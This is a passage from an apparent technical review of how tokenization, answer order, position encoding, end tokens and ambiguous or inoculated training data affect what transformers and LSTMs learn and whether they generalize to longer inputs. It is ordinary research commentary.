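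The gap persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5. It shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be smaller. They suspect that larger models can override the tokenizer's effect, but OpenAI did not disclose what else had changed between versions.

### The tokens a network must write

Singh and Strouse wanted someone to train one architecture on the same data with different number tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this on a small scale in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, with four-layer transformers that learned to add three-digit numbers. They varied the tokens in the problem and the answer separately, and computed the loss only on the answer.

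A network that writes 578 as one token chooses among 1,000 numbers at once, and the loss doesn't show which digit was wrong. If it writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens, it chooses among ten digits three times and gets a correction for each. Across ten seeds, the networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, however the problem was tokenized. The researchers conclude that the difference in learning comes from how the answer is tokenized.

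Their accuracy figures for the five best trained networks of each kind complicate this conclusion:

| Tokens in the problem | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Only the networks with whole numbers on both sides clearly lagged, which looks more like an interaction between the two sides than an effect of the answer alone. Singh and Strouse also found that the problem's tokens matter. When GPT-3.5 wrote commas only in its answer, its accuracy did not recover as it did when the model first repeated the problem with commas.

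Language models with different tokenizers have trained on different problems. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mention how the models split numbers. Another 83 compare models that split numbers differently, without saying so.

Developers still disagree about how many digits a token should hold. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for up to three digits. It cites controlled experiments in which single digits consistently gave better arithmetic. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models with multi-digit tokens got 100% on simple additions, while Gemma 2, a Google model with single-digit tokens, got 98.5%. These models differ in more than their tokenizers, so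 the comparison does not isolate the tokenizer's effect. Cutting numbers from the right is not always better either. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1 8B, which cuts numbers from the left. A version of the module that aligned numbers from the right often failed to train.

### Writing the answer backwards

A language model that writes a sum from left to right in ordinary notation has to write the most difficult digit first. The sum 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so the first digit can depend on the last column. The model therefore has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

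Writing the units first removes the wait. Let a_k and b_k be the digits of the two numbers in column k, counting from the units, and let c_k be the carry into that column. The answer's digit is

s_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10

and the column passes on a carry exactly when s_k < a_k + b_k. The model has just written s_k, so it can recover the carry by comparing that digit with the two above it. Each new digit then depends on five earlier digits, however long the numbers are. Singh and Strouse credit Lee and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, both in 2023, with pointing out that the reversed order gives a simpler algorithm and better results.

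Baeumel and colleagues found signs of the difference inside their networks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answer's second digit from the network's internal state just before it wrote the first. When the networks wrote single digits with the units first, the classifiers' accuracy was near chance, at 11% and 12%. With the hundreds first, it was 29% for networks that read single digits and 69% for networks that read whole numbers. Those networks had already begun to compute later digits, although the loss did not directly reward doing so.

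Reversing the answer does not tell the network which digits belong to the same column. In a longer sum the matching digits are farther apart, and a network that learned the distances from short sums may look in the wrong place. Index hints, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, label each column with a letter. With hints and a reversed answer, 47 + 25 = 72 becomes

a4b7 + a2b5 = b2a7

To write the digit after b, the network can find the two earlier digits labelled b by their label, without counting positions. Zhao and colleagues, whose addition networks succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, used both devices. They cite earlier work in which the combination let transformers add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than those in training.

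Hints change the task, though. A network that adds long numbers with them has learned to add digits and carry, but the labels already show which digits share a column, much as the brackets gave McCoy and colleagues' GRU the parse of each sentence.

### Ways to encode position

Researchers can also put such information into the network. An attention head at position i compares a query vector q_i with a key vector k_j from each position j, and a higher score makes the head draw more on position j. The main schemes differ in how position enters the score:

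| Scheme | How position enters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | q_i · k_j |
| Absolute | Each position has its own vector, added to the word's vector | q_i · k_j, computed from the sums |
| Relative bias | Each distance has a learned number | q_i · k_j + b(i − j) |
| ALiBi | A penalty grows with distance | q_i · k_j − m(i − j) |
| Rotary | The network rotates q_i and k_j by angles proportional to i and j | Depends on the two words and on i − j |

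Absolute position vectors are either learned in training, which leaves unseen positions without one, or computed with sine and cosine formulas that work for any position. T5's relative bias uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold, so the network always has a value to use. Many language models, including PaLM and Llama, use rotary encoding.

A decoder-only transformer can compute positions without any position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, the start-of-text token gets a weight of 1/t, which indicates the current token's position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that the first layer can recover positions.

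They also compared all five schemes on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. They trained networks of about 107 million parameters from scratch, with three seeds for each scheme and task. For most tasks, the training inputs had lengths up to 20 and the test inputs up to 40. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On longer inputs, networks without position encoding ranked best overall, with relative bias close behind. ALiBi came in the middle, and absolute and rotary encoding did poorly. Every scheme had the same hyperparameters, so part of the ranking may reflect which schemes those settings suited.

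### Why the rankings disagree

Other experiments have ranked the schemes differently. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) found that ALiBi generalized best to longer inputs in most settings, that rotary encoding did very poorly, and that networks without position encoding mostly did worse than ALiBi.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, got the opposite result to Kazemnejad and colleagues for absolute positions. Their networks had to copy strings in which no token occurs twice, or pick out every second or third token of such strings. They trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths from 101 to 150. They also gave the networks without an encoding a much wider hyperparameter search:

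| Task | Absolute positions | No encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every token | 98.6% | 4.4% |
| Copy every second token | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Copy every third token | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The difference probably comes from how they trained. They placed each short input at a random point in a longer range of positions, so every position vector got some training. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiment, the longer test inputs used positions that had never occurred in training, so the poor result for absolute positions is partly due to the training data.

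*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) uses the same idea as a general remedy. It gives training inputs random position values from a wide range, so the large values in a long test input are not new to the network. On one task, networks trained this way on lengths up to 40 did well on lengths from 41 to 500. They reached this performance much faster than networks trained on lengths up to 500, because short inputs allowed 168 training steps per second instead of 22. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) reports that random position values help absolute, rotary and ALiBi encoding. The gain was smallest for ALiBi, which still did worse than networks without position encoding on copying, reversing, addition and SCAN.

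Long inputs cause a second difficulty that better position values can't remove. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies a task in which a network only has to pick the right position. The learned rule carried over exactly to longer inputs with rotary encoding, but remained specific to the training range with absolute positions. Even when the rule carried over, accuracy declined with length because the right position had to compete with more positions for attention.

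In 2024, McLeish and colleagues designed Abacus embeddings for arithmetic, which give each digit an extra vector for its place within its own number, so digits in the same column share a vector. They serve a similar purpose to index hints but leave the text unchanged. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites them among the position encodings that have made transformers succeed at addition.

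The same study has the widest recent comparison of general-purpose encodings. It tested nine encodings with three network sizes and five seeds each, training on lengths from 8 to 32 and testing on lengths up to 256. No encoding worked on every task. Absolute positions from sine and cosine formulas worked for looking up an item by its number, while relative positions worked for finding what had followed an earlier copy of the current token. Only one run learned to track unlimited nesting of one kind of bracket. It used no position encoding, and the other four seeds at the same network size failed. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the 135 runs succeeds at every length, so their results show what a transformer can learn, not what it usually learns.

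### Knowing when to stop

A network may produce the right content but stop too early. Answers normally finish with an end-of-sequence token, which the network must predict like any other. If no training answer is longer than 22 tokens, the network can learn that every answer ends by then. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether having to predict the end also harms the content, by training some networks with the end token and others without it, then measuring only the content.

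One experiment used LSTMs that read strings of two kinds of bracket. The score is how often the network put at least four fifths of its probability for closing brackets on the correct one. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings, and the scores are medians over five runs:

| Deepest nesting | Length in training | Length in test | With end token | Without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
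| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |

The internal states of the LSTMs trained with the end token varied with position in the string, and on long strings they drifted outside the range seen in training. The states of the LSTMs trained without it varied less with position, but a simple classifier could still tell from them where a string may end, with 92% to 100% accuracy on the long strings. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the end token helped less consistently.

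For transformers, Csordás and colleagues trace the problem mainly to absolute positions. They used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. The length cutoff is the longest output in training, and the test uses longer ones. They varied the position encoding and whether the layers shared one set of weights. These are the shares of test commands translated entirely correctly, as medians over five runs:

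| Network | Cutoff 22 | Cutoff 25 | Cutoff 26 | Cutoff 27 | Cutoff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, absolute positions | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Standard, relative positions | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared layers, absolute positions | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Shared layers, relative positions | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All these networks had to predict the end token. With a cutoff of 40, the longest test output has only 48 actions, yet the networks with absolute positions got none of the test outputs right. A tendency to stop by position 40 can explain this. Poor composition of commands can't easily explain it, because these networks had seen many more kinds of command in training than those trained at the lower cutoffs.

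The low scores at cutoff 22 have another cause. About 80% of the test commands follow a pattern, such as "walk around left thrice", that produces 24 actions and so never occurs in training. A network that handled length perfectly but couldn't generalize to the missing pattern would score about 0.20, as both networks with relative positions did. The original SCAN test therefore confounded length with new combinations.

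At cutoff 26, sharing layers lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.21 with absolute positions and raised it from 0.61 to 1.00 with relative ones. Someone who tested layer sharing only with absolute positions would have concluded that it does not help.

### What theory predicts

Theorists have tried to work out which tasks a transformer could extend to any length. One approach uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs convert directly into transformers. In its basic form, information moves between positions only by counting:

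C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i at which a given condition holds

A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing, and the same program works at every length. Huang and colleagues extended the language with limited information about position, such as whether a position is odd or even. They then considered an idealized learner that chooses the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to a given length. They proved that if a program in the extended language solves the task and the training length is large enough, the learner is also correct on inputs twice as long.

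Copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length fall outside the guarantee. The proof splits an input of length 2N in half and bounds how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. For tasks within the guarantee, this is at most C · log N bits, where C doesn't depend on the length. Copying a string of N random ones and zeros requires N bits, which exceeds C · log N for large enough N, whatever the value of C.

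Huang and colleagues' experiments closely matched this theory. They tested transformers on 17 simple formal languages, and the models generalized to longer strings on the 13 for which a program exists but not on the other four. Copying failed when tokens could repeat and worked when they couldn't, as the theory predicts.

The theory doesn't give a required length for the training inputs, and it covers only networks with absolute position encodings or none. A task outside the guarantee may still be learnable over the lengths tested. The result for addition is for plain addition, without column labels or Abacus embeddings.

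Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories against their trained networks, and basic C-RASP did best, with 13 correct predictions out of 16 on length generalization. Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success, because a proof that some transformer solves a task does not show that training will produce that transformer. A correct prediction of failure can still have the wrong explanation. According to several theories, no transformer of fixed size can compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd) at all lengths. But with 65,536 training examples of only eight bits, the networks reached just 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data, where guessing gives about 50%. They had failed to learn parity even on eight-bit inputs, so the experiment could not test the predicted limit on longer ones.

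Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, proved that a guarantee of generalization to longer inputs does not carry over to other ways of splitting training and test data. Even with the same set of possible rules, a different split can make the amount of training needed arbitrarily large. A proof that transformers extend a task to longer inputs therefore does not show that they will generalize correctly in question formation, where the test sentences differ from the training questions in structure.

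### Part of the architecture, or a nuisance to vary

Position encoding is arguably part of the architecture, because it enters the formula for attention and every transformer design either uses a scheme or omits one. On this reading, the SCAN table compares four architectures, and a researcher can fairly say that a three-layer transformer with absolute positions stops too early, but the claim must name the encoding. For example, Zhao and colleagues' addition networks all used rotary encoding, so their success rates apply to transformers with rotary encoding.

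Researchers can also treat the position encoding as a nuisance variable, like the random seed, which is the right approach for claims about transformers in general. Such a claim has to hold when the encoding changes, and the claim that transformers cannot extend SCAN commands did not hold. Even a ranking of the encodings changed with the task and with how researchers assigned positions in training.

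Tokenization determines what the network must predict at each step, so it is part of the training objective as well as a possible nuisance variable outside the network. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the training objective affected which grammatical rule the networks learned.

Evidence that the architecture itself causes a failure must rule out other explanations. The network should do well at the training lengths, a condition that was not met for parity in Altabaa and colleagues' experiment. The failure should persist across encodings, tokenizations and orders of writing, with enough tuning and seeds for each, and the scoring should distinguish wrong content from stopping too early. Ideally, a proof would predict both the failure and the network's success on a similar task, and another architecture would succeed on the same inputs.

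A proof covers plain addition, but changing the number format and position encoding has helped transformers add longer numbers. Copying strings with repeated tokens is a stronger candidate for a failure that such changes can't remove. Transformers can learn to copy long strings, but those trained on short strings often fail on longer ones. The proof predicts both this failure and their success on strings without repeated tokens. However, Huang and colleagues tested copying only with absolute position encodings and with no position encoding, so another encoding might still remove the failure.

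## Ambiguous training data, inoculation and test design

An experiment on inductive bias starts from a list of rules, usually two, that fit the training data. If an unlisted rule also fits and gives the same test answers as a listed one, the experimenter will mistake a network that learned the unlisted rule for one that learned the listed rule. Researchers have found this fault, and some related ones, in tasks that others had used to compare architectures. Some groups have moved away from fully ambiguous training data. In a method they call inoculation, they mix in a few disambiguating examples and measure how many a network needs before it changes its rule.

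### A rule that nobody had listed

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, reduced the choice between the hierarchical and linear rules to four training examples. Each input has nine symbols, and the network must output one:

- aaaaaaaaa → a
- aaaabaaaa → b
- bbbbbbbbb → b
- bbbbabbbb → a

The hierarchical rule treats the string as nested, with matching symbols on either side of a centre, and outputs the middle symbol. The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol. Both rules give the same output for strings of nine symbols, so the test used strings of the same shape with 5 to 13 symbols. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each architecture with 100 seeds and counted the networks that followed one rule on every test string. By that measure, 69% of the transformers were hierarchical and none were linear, while every convolutional network was linear. 30% of LSTMs with attention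 and 5% of those without it were hierarchical.

These results conflict with those of McCoy and colleagues, whose LSTMs nearly always followed the linear rule on questions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attributed the conflict to dropout and wrote that learners shift to the linear rule when dropout is low. They used a dropout rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1. Their appendix supports only part of this explanation. Without dropout, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs showed no significant preference for either rule, and their transformers still favoured the hierarchical rule, although only 5% followed it perfectly.

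Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that a third rule also fits the four examples: output the symbol that occurs least often. They call this counting. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings, any odd symbol is always in the middle, so the middle symbol and the rarest symbol are always the same. Wilson and Frank therefore built a test in which the odd symbol can be anywhere:

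| String | Hierarchical (middle symbol) | Linear (fifth symbol) | Counting (rarest symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaabaa | a | b | b |

With only two possible answers, no single string can separate all three rules, but each of the last three strings isolates one of them.

Wilson and Frank again trained 100 seeds of each original architecture with the original hyperparameters. This time 79% of the transformers followed the counting rule on every test string, and none followed the hierarchical rule. Most of the convolutional networks (84%) still followed the linear rule. No LSTM followed any one of the three rules on every test string. On strings that separate the hierarchical and linear rules, however, the median LSTM gave the hierarchical answer 88% of the time without attention and 75% with it. The transformers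 that had appeared to follow the hierarchical rule in the original experiment had probably been counting too.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni had a second measure, description length, that is more sensitive than counting perfect seeds. The network first trains on the ambiguous examples, then receives test examples labelled by one of the rules, a few at a time. Before each new batch, the experimenter records how badly the network predicts it. The total is

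L = −Σ log p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t)

where p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t) is the probability that the network gives to the rule's answer for batch t after training on everything before it. A low total means that the network needs little help to follow the rule. For transformers the total was 4.8 for the hierarchical rule and 35.0 for the linear rule. But on those test strings the hierarchical and counting rules give identical answers, so the low total is as much evidence for counting as for hierarchy. A more sensitive measure cannot make up for a test that leaves two rules together.

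Wilson and Frank then tried to steer the networks towards the hierarchical rule with richer training data. They trained on 40 strings of 3 to 11 symbols, a mixture of lengths that no fixed-position rule can fit, and all 100 transformers counted. When they made short strings more common, as a recursive grammar would, 95% counted. When they marked the nesting with brackets, so that *babab* became *[b[a[b]a]b]*, the share that counted throughout fell to 70% for the first dataset and 18% for the second, but still none followed the hierarchical rule.

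With brackets, 74% and 55% of the convolutional networks gave the hierarchical answer on every string. A reviewer pointed out that the brackets had created yet another rule, which is to output the symbol with an opening bracket just before it and a closing one just after. A network can follow that rule by checking only neighbouring symbols, so the result is weak evidence that the networks used hierarchy.

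These tasks have at most 40 training examples, and they don't show that transformers trained on 100,000 English sentences count anything. But they are a reason to check the English tests for unlisted rules. For instance, a network that moves the first auxiliary not directly after *who* or *that* would correctly pick *does* in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". "My walrus who the dogs do like does move" exposes this rule, because the network would wrongly pick *do*.

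Ahuja and colleagues scored all the verbs in each sentence of their simple agreement task, instead of only the main verb, to rule out the shortcut of always agreeing with the first noun. That shortcut scores 33% on this measure, and their language models did substantially better.

### When the test changes with the training data

Another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks tests whether networks can combine a known word with a known modifier. The network learns to map each of 40 input symbols to its own output symbol. If the word *thrice* precedes a symbol, the network must write the output three times. The training data contain all 40 symbols alone and M of them with *thrice*. The test contains the remaining symbols with *thrice*, so there are 34, 16 and 4 test items when M is 6, 24 and 36.

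Kharitonov and Chaabouni again counted the seeds that were right on every test item, and Wilson and Frank objected that this gets easier as the test shrinks. If a network gets each item right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect score is q^(40−M). For a network that is right 90% of the time whatever M is, the chances come close to the scores that Kharitonov and Chaabouni reported for convolutional networks:

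| Symbols trained with *thrice* | Test items | Chance of a perfect score at 90% per item | Perfect convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 3% | 0% |
| 24 | 16 | 19% | 13% |
| 36 | 4 | 66% | 75% |

A network's errors are rarely independent, so the match is only suggestive. Description length, which averages over examples, also moved towards the *thrice* rule as M grew, so the trend was probably real, but the number of perfect seeds exaggerates it.

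Wilson and Frank raised the number of symbols to 100 and tested on the same 50 or so items for every M. Only three of 300 convolutional networks then gave the same kind of answer throughout, and only one of those had learned what *thrice* means. No LSTM or transformer was fully consistent. But the new design also changed the training data. At the largest M, networks had seen *thrice* with 90% of the symbols in the original experiment but only 36% in the new one, so some of the drop in consistency could come from weaker training evidence. Keeping 40 symbols and testing on the same four for every M would have isolated the effect of test size.

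They also sorted the networks' answers into 22 patterns instead of two. Transformers often wrote three copies of a wrong symbol, which suggests that they had learned that *thrice* calls for three symbols but not which symbol to repeat. The original scoring had no category for such an answer.

An accidental gap in the training data can also cause failures. The usual SCAN test excludes combinations containing *jump* from the training data, and nearly all of Wilson and Frank's networks did badly on it. When the training data included *jump* in other combinations but never under *twice* or *thrice*, every architecture got most of the test commands right. The remaining errors were more frequent when *jump* stood directly before *twice* or *thrice* than when other words came between them, although the adjacent cases are simpler. Wilson and Frank suspect that the networks were reacting to word pairs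 absent from training, such as "jump twice". If so, the usual SCAN result is weaker evidence about whether an architecture can combine meanings than researchers have assumed.

### The German passive task

The faults in the German passive task come from grammar. Mueller and colleagues created this task, in which a network turns an active sentence into a passive one. The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and the linear rule moves the second noun. In training, the second noun is always the object. In the generalization set, the subject has a prepositional phrase, as in "her yak by her zebras amused her newt", so the second noun is *zebras* and the rules give different outputs.

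That works in English, but German nouns and articles change form with their role. "The lion" is *der Löwe* as a subject, *den Löwen* as a direct object and *dem Löwen* after a preposition such as *bei*. DuSell and Cotterell point out that the second noun therefore has the object form in every training sentence and the prepositional form in every generalization sentence, so the case endings alone distinguish the two sets. A network could learn to move whichever noun has the object form and score as hierarchical without identifying any phrases. Their ordinary transformer showed a strong hierarchical preference on this task, as they expected given the flaw.

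They found two smaller faults. *Den Löwen* can also be a plural form, so some sentences have two possible passives, but the task accepts only one. The generalization set contained wrong subject forms, such as *der Löwen*, so a correct answer would be marked wrong. They corrected those forms, but the mismatch in case is part of the design.

### Inoculation and the linguistic rule

All these tests measure what a network does after training on fully ambiguous data. Inoculation instead varies the amount of disambiguating evidence. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced it in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to explain why models that do well on a standard test often fail on a challenge set, a collection of examples that targets a suspected weakness. Either the training data lacked such examples or the model can't handle them. To find out which, they trained the models a little further on part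 of the challenge set.

After training on 100 examples, one model closed more than 90% of the performance gap on two challenge sets for natural language inference without losing accuracy on the original test set. This suggests that its earlier errors came from gaps in the training data. Further training barely helped with misspelled words, so that weakness may lie in the model itself.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, applied the method to inductive bias. Their dataset, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks, in each of which a network sorts sentences into two classes. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in *-ing*, and one surface feature is whether the sentence contains *the*. These simplified sentences show how the pair works:

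| Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* | Correct class | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes | 1 | Ambiguous |
| Cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | 0 | Ambiguous |
| Cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | 1 | Disambiguating |
| The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes | 0 | Disambiguating |

The inoculation rate was 0, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%, meaning that 0, 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences were disambiguating. The test sentences were all disambiguating but came from different templates. For tasks that depend on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test also used words that were not in the training data. A network therefore could not pass by remembering the inoculating examples.

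The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a network's answers and the correct classes. If both classes are equally common and the network does equally well on each, the score is

2q − 1

where q is the share of test sentences on which it follows the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means that it always follows the linguistic rule, −1 that it always follows the surface rule, and 0 that it favours neither.

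The networks were versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 of them, three on each of four amounts of text, and added the public version, which had read about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every network on each task at each rate with three learning rates. They also ran nine control tasks with a single feature and no ambiguity, and discarded results for any feature that a network could not learn in its control. The linguistic rule began to win at these rates:

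| Words of pre-training text | Inoculation rate at which the linguistic rule overtakes | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Incomplete even at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Around zero | Few or none |

Most networks passed the control tasks, including many with little pre-training, so they could detect the linguistic features long before they relied on them. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the extra pre-training goes into learning which features matter. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested small language models on 11 of the MSGS tasks and found a similar gap, with models mostly scoring above 0.9 on the control tasks and lower on the ambiguous ones.

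The 30-billion-word row needs some caution because it comes from one model that another group had trained. That model also saw more kinds of text and was the largest network in the study, so the amount of text is not the only difference. The rates also depend on which surface feature competes with the linguistic rule. Most networks ignored sentence length in favour of the linguistic rule without any inoculation, but they strongly preferred to sort sentences by whether they were in title case. Anyone claiming that a model "has a linguistic bias" therefore has to specify which surface feature the linguistic rule competed with.

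### Features that are easy to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to explain why some pairs of features need more inoculation than others. In their terms, a task has a target feature, which always determines the correct answer, and a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. They predicted that a network would need less evidence against the spurious feature if the target feature was easier to extract from its internal representations. They measured extractability by description length, this time for a network that learns to detect a single feature, and took the ratio

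description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature

so a high ratio means that the target feature is relatively easy.

They first trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and inoculating 0.1% of the 200,000 training sequences was enough for perfect accuracy. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

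The prediction also held for pre-trained language models on 20 datasets of English sentences, which covered subject-verb agreement and two other grammatical patterns. Lovering and colleagues tested inoculation rates from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which a model became almost perfect on each dataset. The rank correlation between this rate and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. At the highest ratios, the models followed the target feature even with no inoculation.

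Part of this correlation may come from how they measured extractability. To estimate how extractable a target feature was in the English data, they trained the whole model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, which is very close to what the model has to learn from the inoculating examples. They don't claim that extractability causes the preference. Extractability also varies from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which applied the idea to reinforcement learning, measured it with five seeds and reported one ratio as 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.42.

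In the English experiments, the networks could also have learned an unlisted rule, "answer yes if both features are present". Lovering and colleagues inoculated only with sentences that had the spurious feature alone, which belong to the negative class, so the training data fit this rule as well as the rule "answer yes if the target feature is present". Only a sentence with the target feature alone can distinguish the two. The number experiments tested such sequences, and the networks often failed on them. The English tests left out such sentences because they are hard to construct. Warstadt and colleagues avoided the problem by inoculating with both kinds of disambiguating sentence.

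### Reading an inoculation curve

Ahuja and colleagues also tested a high inoculation rate of about 9%, adding 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 in the English question task. The language model then generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, without the fluctuation of the original runs. They found no linear sub-network under any of the 128 pruning settings they tried. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no hierarchical sub-network. With that many disambiguating examples, the data determine which rule the network learns, so the experiment can't show how strongly the network was biased toward one rule beforehand.

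An inoculation curve does show this. For an architecture A, it plots

p_A(r) = the share of seeds that follow the hierarchical rule at inoculation rate r

and the usual experiment reports only p_A(0). Suppose that three architectures gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Inoculation rate | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 | Architecture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
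| 1% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three architectures would be classified as linear if tested only at rate zero. The curve shows that Architecture 1 stops following the linear rule after a handful of examples, while Architecture 2 does so only after many more. Architecture 3 may be unable to learn the hierarchical rule, at least with this training recipe, in which case its score at rate zero is not evidence of a preference. Warstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks with 10 million and 1 billion words of pre-training, which both favoured the surface rules at rate zero and differed only in how much evidence it took to change that.

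The curve is also more directly relevant to Chomsky's argument. In corpus counts, disambiguating questions make up at most about 0.2% of the sentences children hear, so a comparison with children should use p_A(r) at rates that low. An architecture that fails at a rate of zero but succeeds at those low rates would be a reasonable model of a child.

The inoculation rate alone isn't enough to compare two studies. A rate of 0.1% meant about two examples in Lovering and colleagues' English experiments, 10 in Warstadt and colleagues' and 200 in the number experiments. Nobody seems to have tested whether the rate or the number of examples matters more, so studies should report both.

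### Whether an added example changes the question

One objection to including disambiguating examples in the training data is that inductive bias is a preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Even one such example makes the linear rule fit worse than the hierarchical one, so the experiment then measures how a network responds to evidence. A defender of Chomsky's argument could add that the interesting learner is the one that needs no such evidence.

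Under the strict definition, only p_A(0) measures inductive bias. Inoculation still includes that measurement, because every curve starts at rate zero, and the later points show how much disambiguating data it takes to change the network's preference. Even the result at rate zero can depend on other features of the training data. Qin and colleagues' centre-embedded copies changed the rule the network learned, although the training data contained no disambiguating questions.

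The added examples may teach something narrower than the rule. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) simulated adding counterexamples to training data and found that models improved on similar examples but were unlikely to start relying on the stronger feature in general. Liu and colleagues saw a model recover completely on a numerical reasoning challenge set after 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic. In that set, 35% of examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label, so three simple rules were enough to score above 80%. The model had probably replaced one shortcut with another, and its accuracy on the original task fell substantially. Testing on new templates and new words, as Warstadt and colleagues did, guards against mistaking a new shortcut for the rule.

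Speed of learning is harder to separate from preference. A network that learns everything quickly will switch to the hierarchical rule after few examples even if it has no bias toward hierarchy. Inoculating in both directions separates the two. If a network needs 10 examples to adopt the hierarchical rule and 1,000 to adopt the linear one, general speed can't explain the difference. Ahuja and colleagues ran both directions, but at only one large dose, so they couldn't compare the amounts needed. Networks that already follow the hierarchical rule at rate zero can only be ranked by how many linear examples it takes before they stop following it.

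Kharitonov and Chaabouni's description length works on the same principle, measuring how much help the network needs with each rule in turn. It covers only the rules they listed. An inoculation curve is also limited to listed rules, since it counts a seed as hierarchical if its answers match the hierarchical rule on the test. Wilson and Frank sorted every answer into patterns, which at least shows how often a network did something that none of the listed rules predicted.

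## Testing a claim across many reasonable choices

To test which rule transformers prefer on English questions, researchers have to choose when to stop training, a training objective, a depth, a mixture of sentences and a way of scoring. Several options are defensible for each choice, and different options can give different answers. A specification is one complete set of these choices, and most studies report one or a few. Psychologists faced the same problem when analyzing survey data and developed two related methods, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis, in which researchers run the test under every reasonable specification and report all the results.

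### Listing the choices

*Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing a study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that fertile days of the menstrual cycle made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious. The p value was 0.012, so if fertility made no difference, an effect at least this strong would turn up by chance in about one in 80 studies. By convention, a p value below 0.05 counts as significant.

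To get from the questionnaires to that number, the researchers had made five decisions that could reasonably have gone another way:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options, all from the same team's papers)
- how to estimate the start of a woman's next period (two options)
- whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single, counts as in a relationship or is left out (three options)
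- whether to leave out women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
- whether to leave out women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

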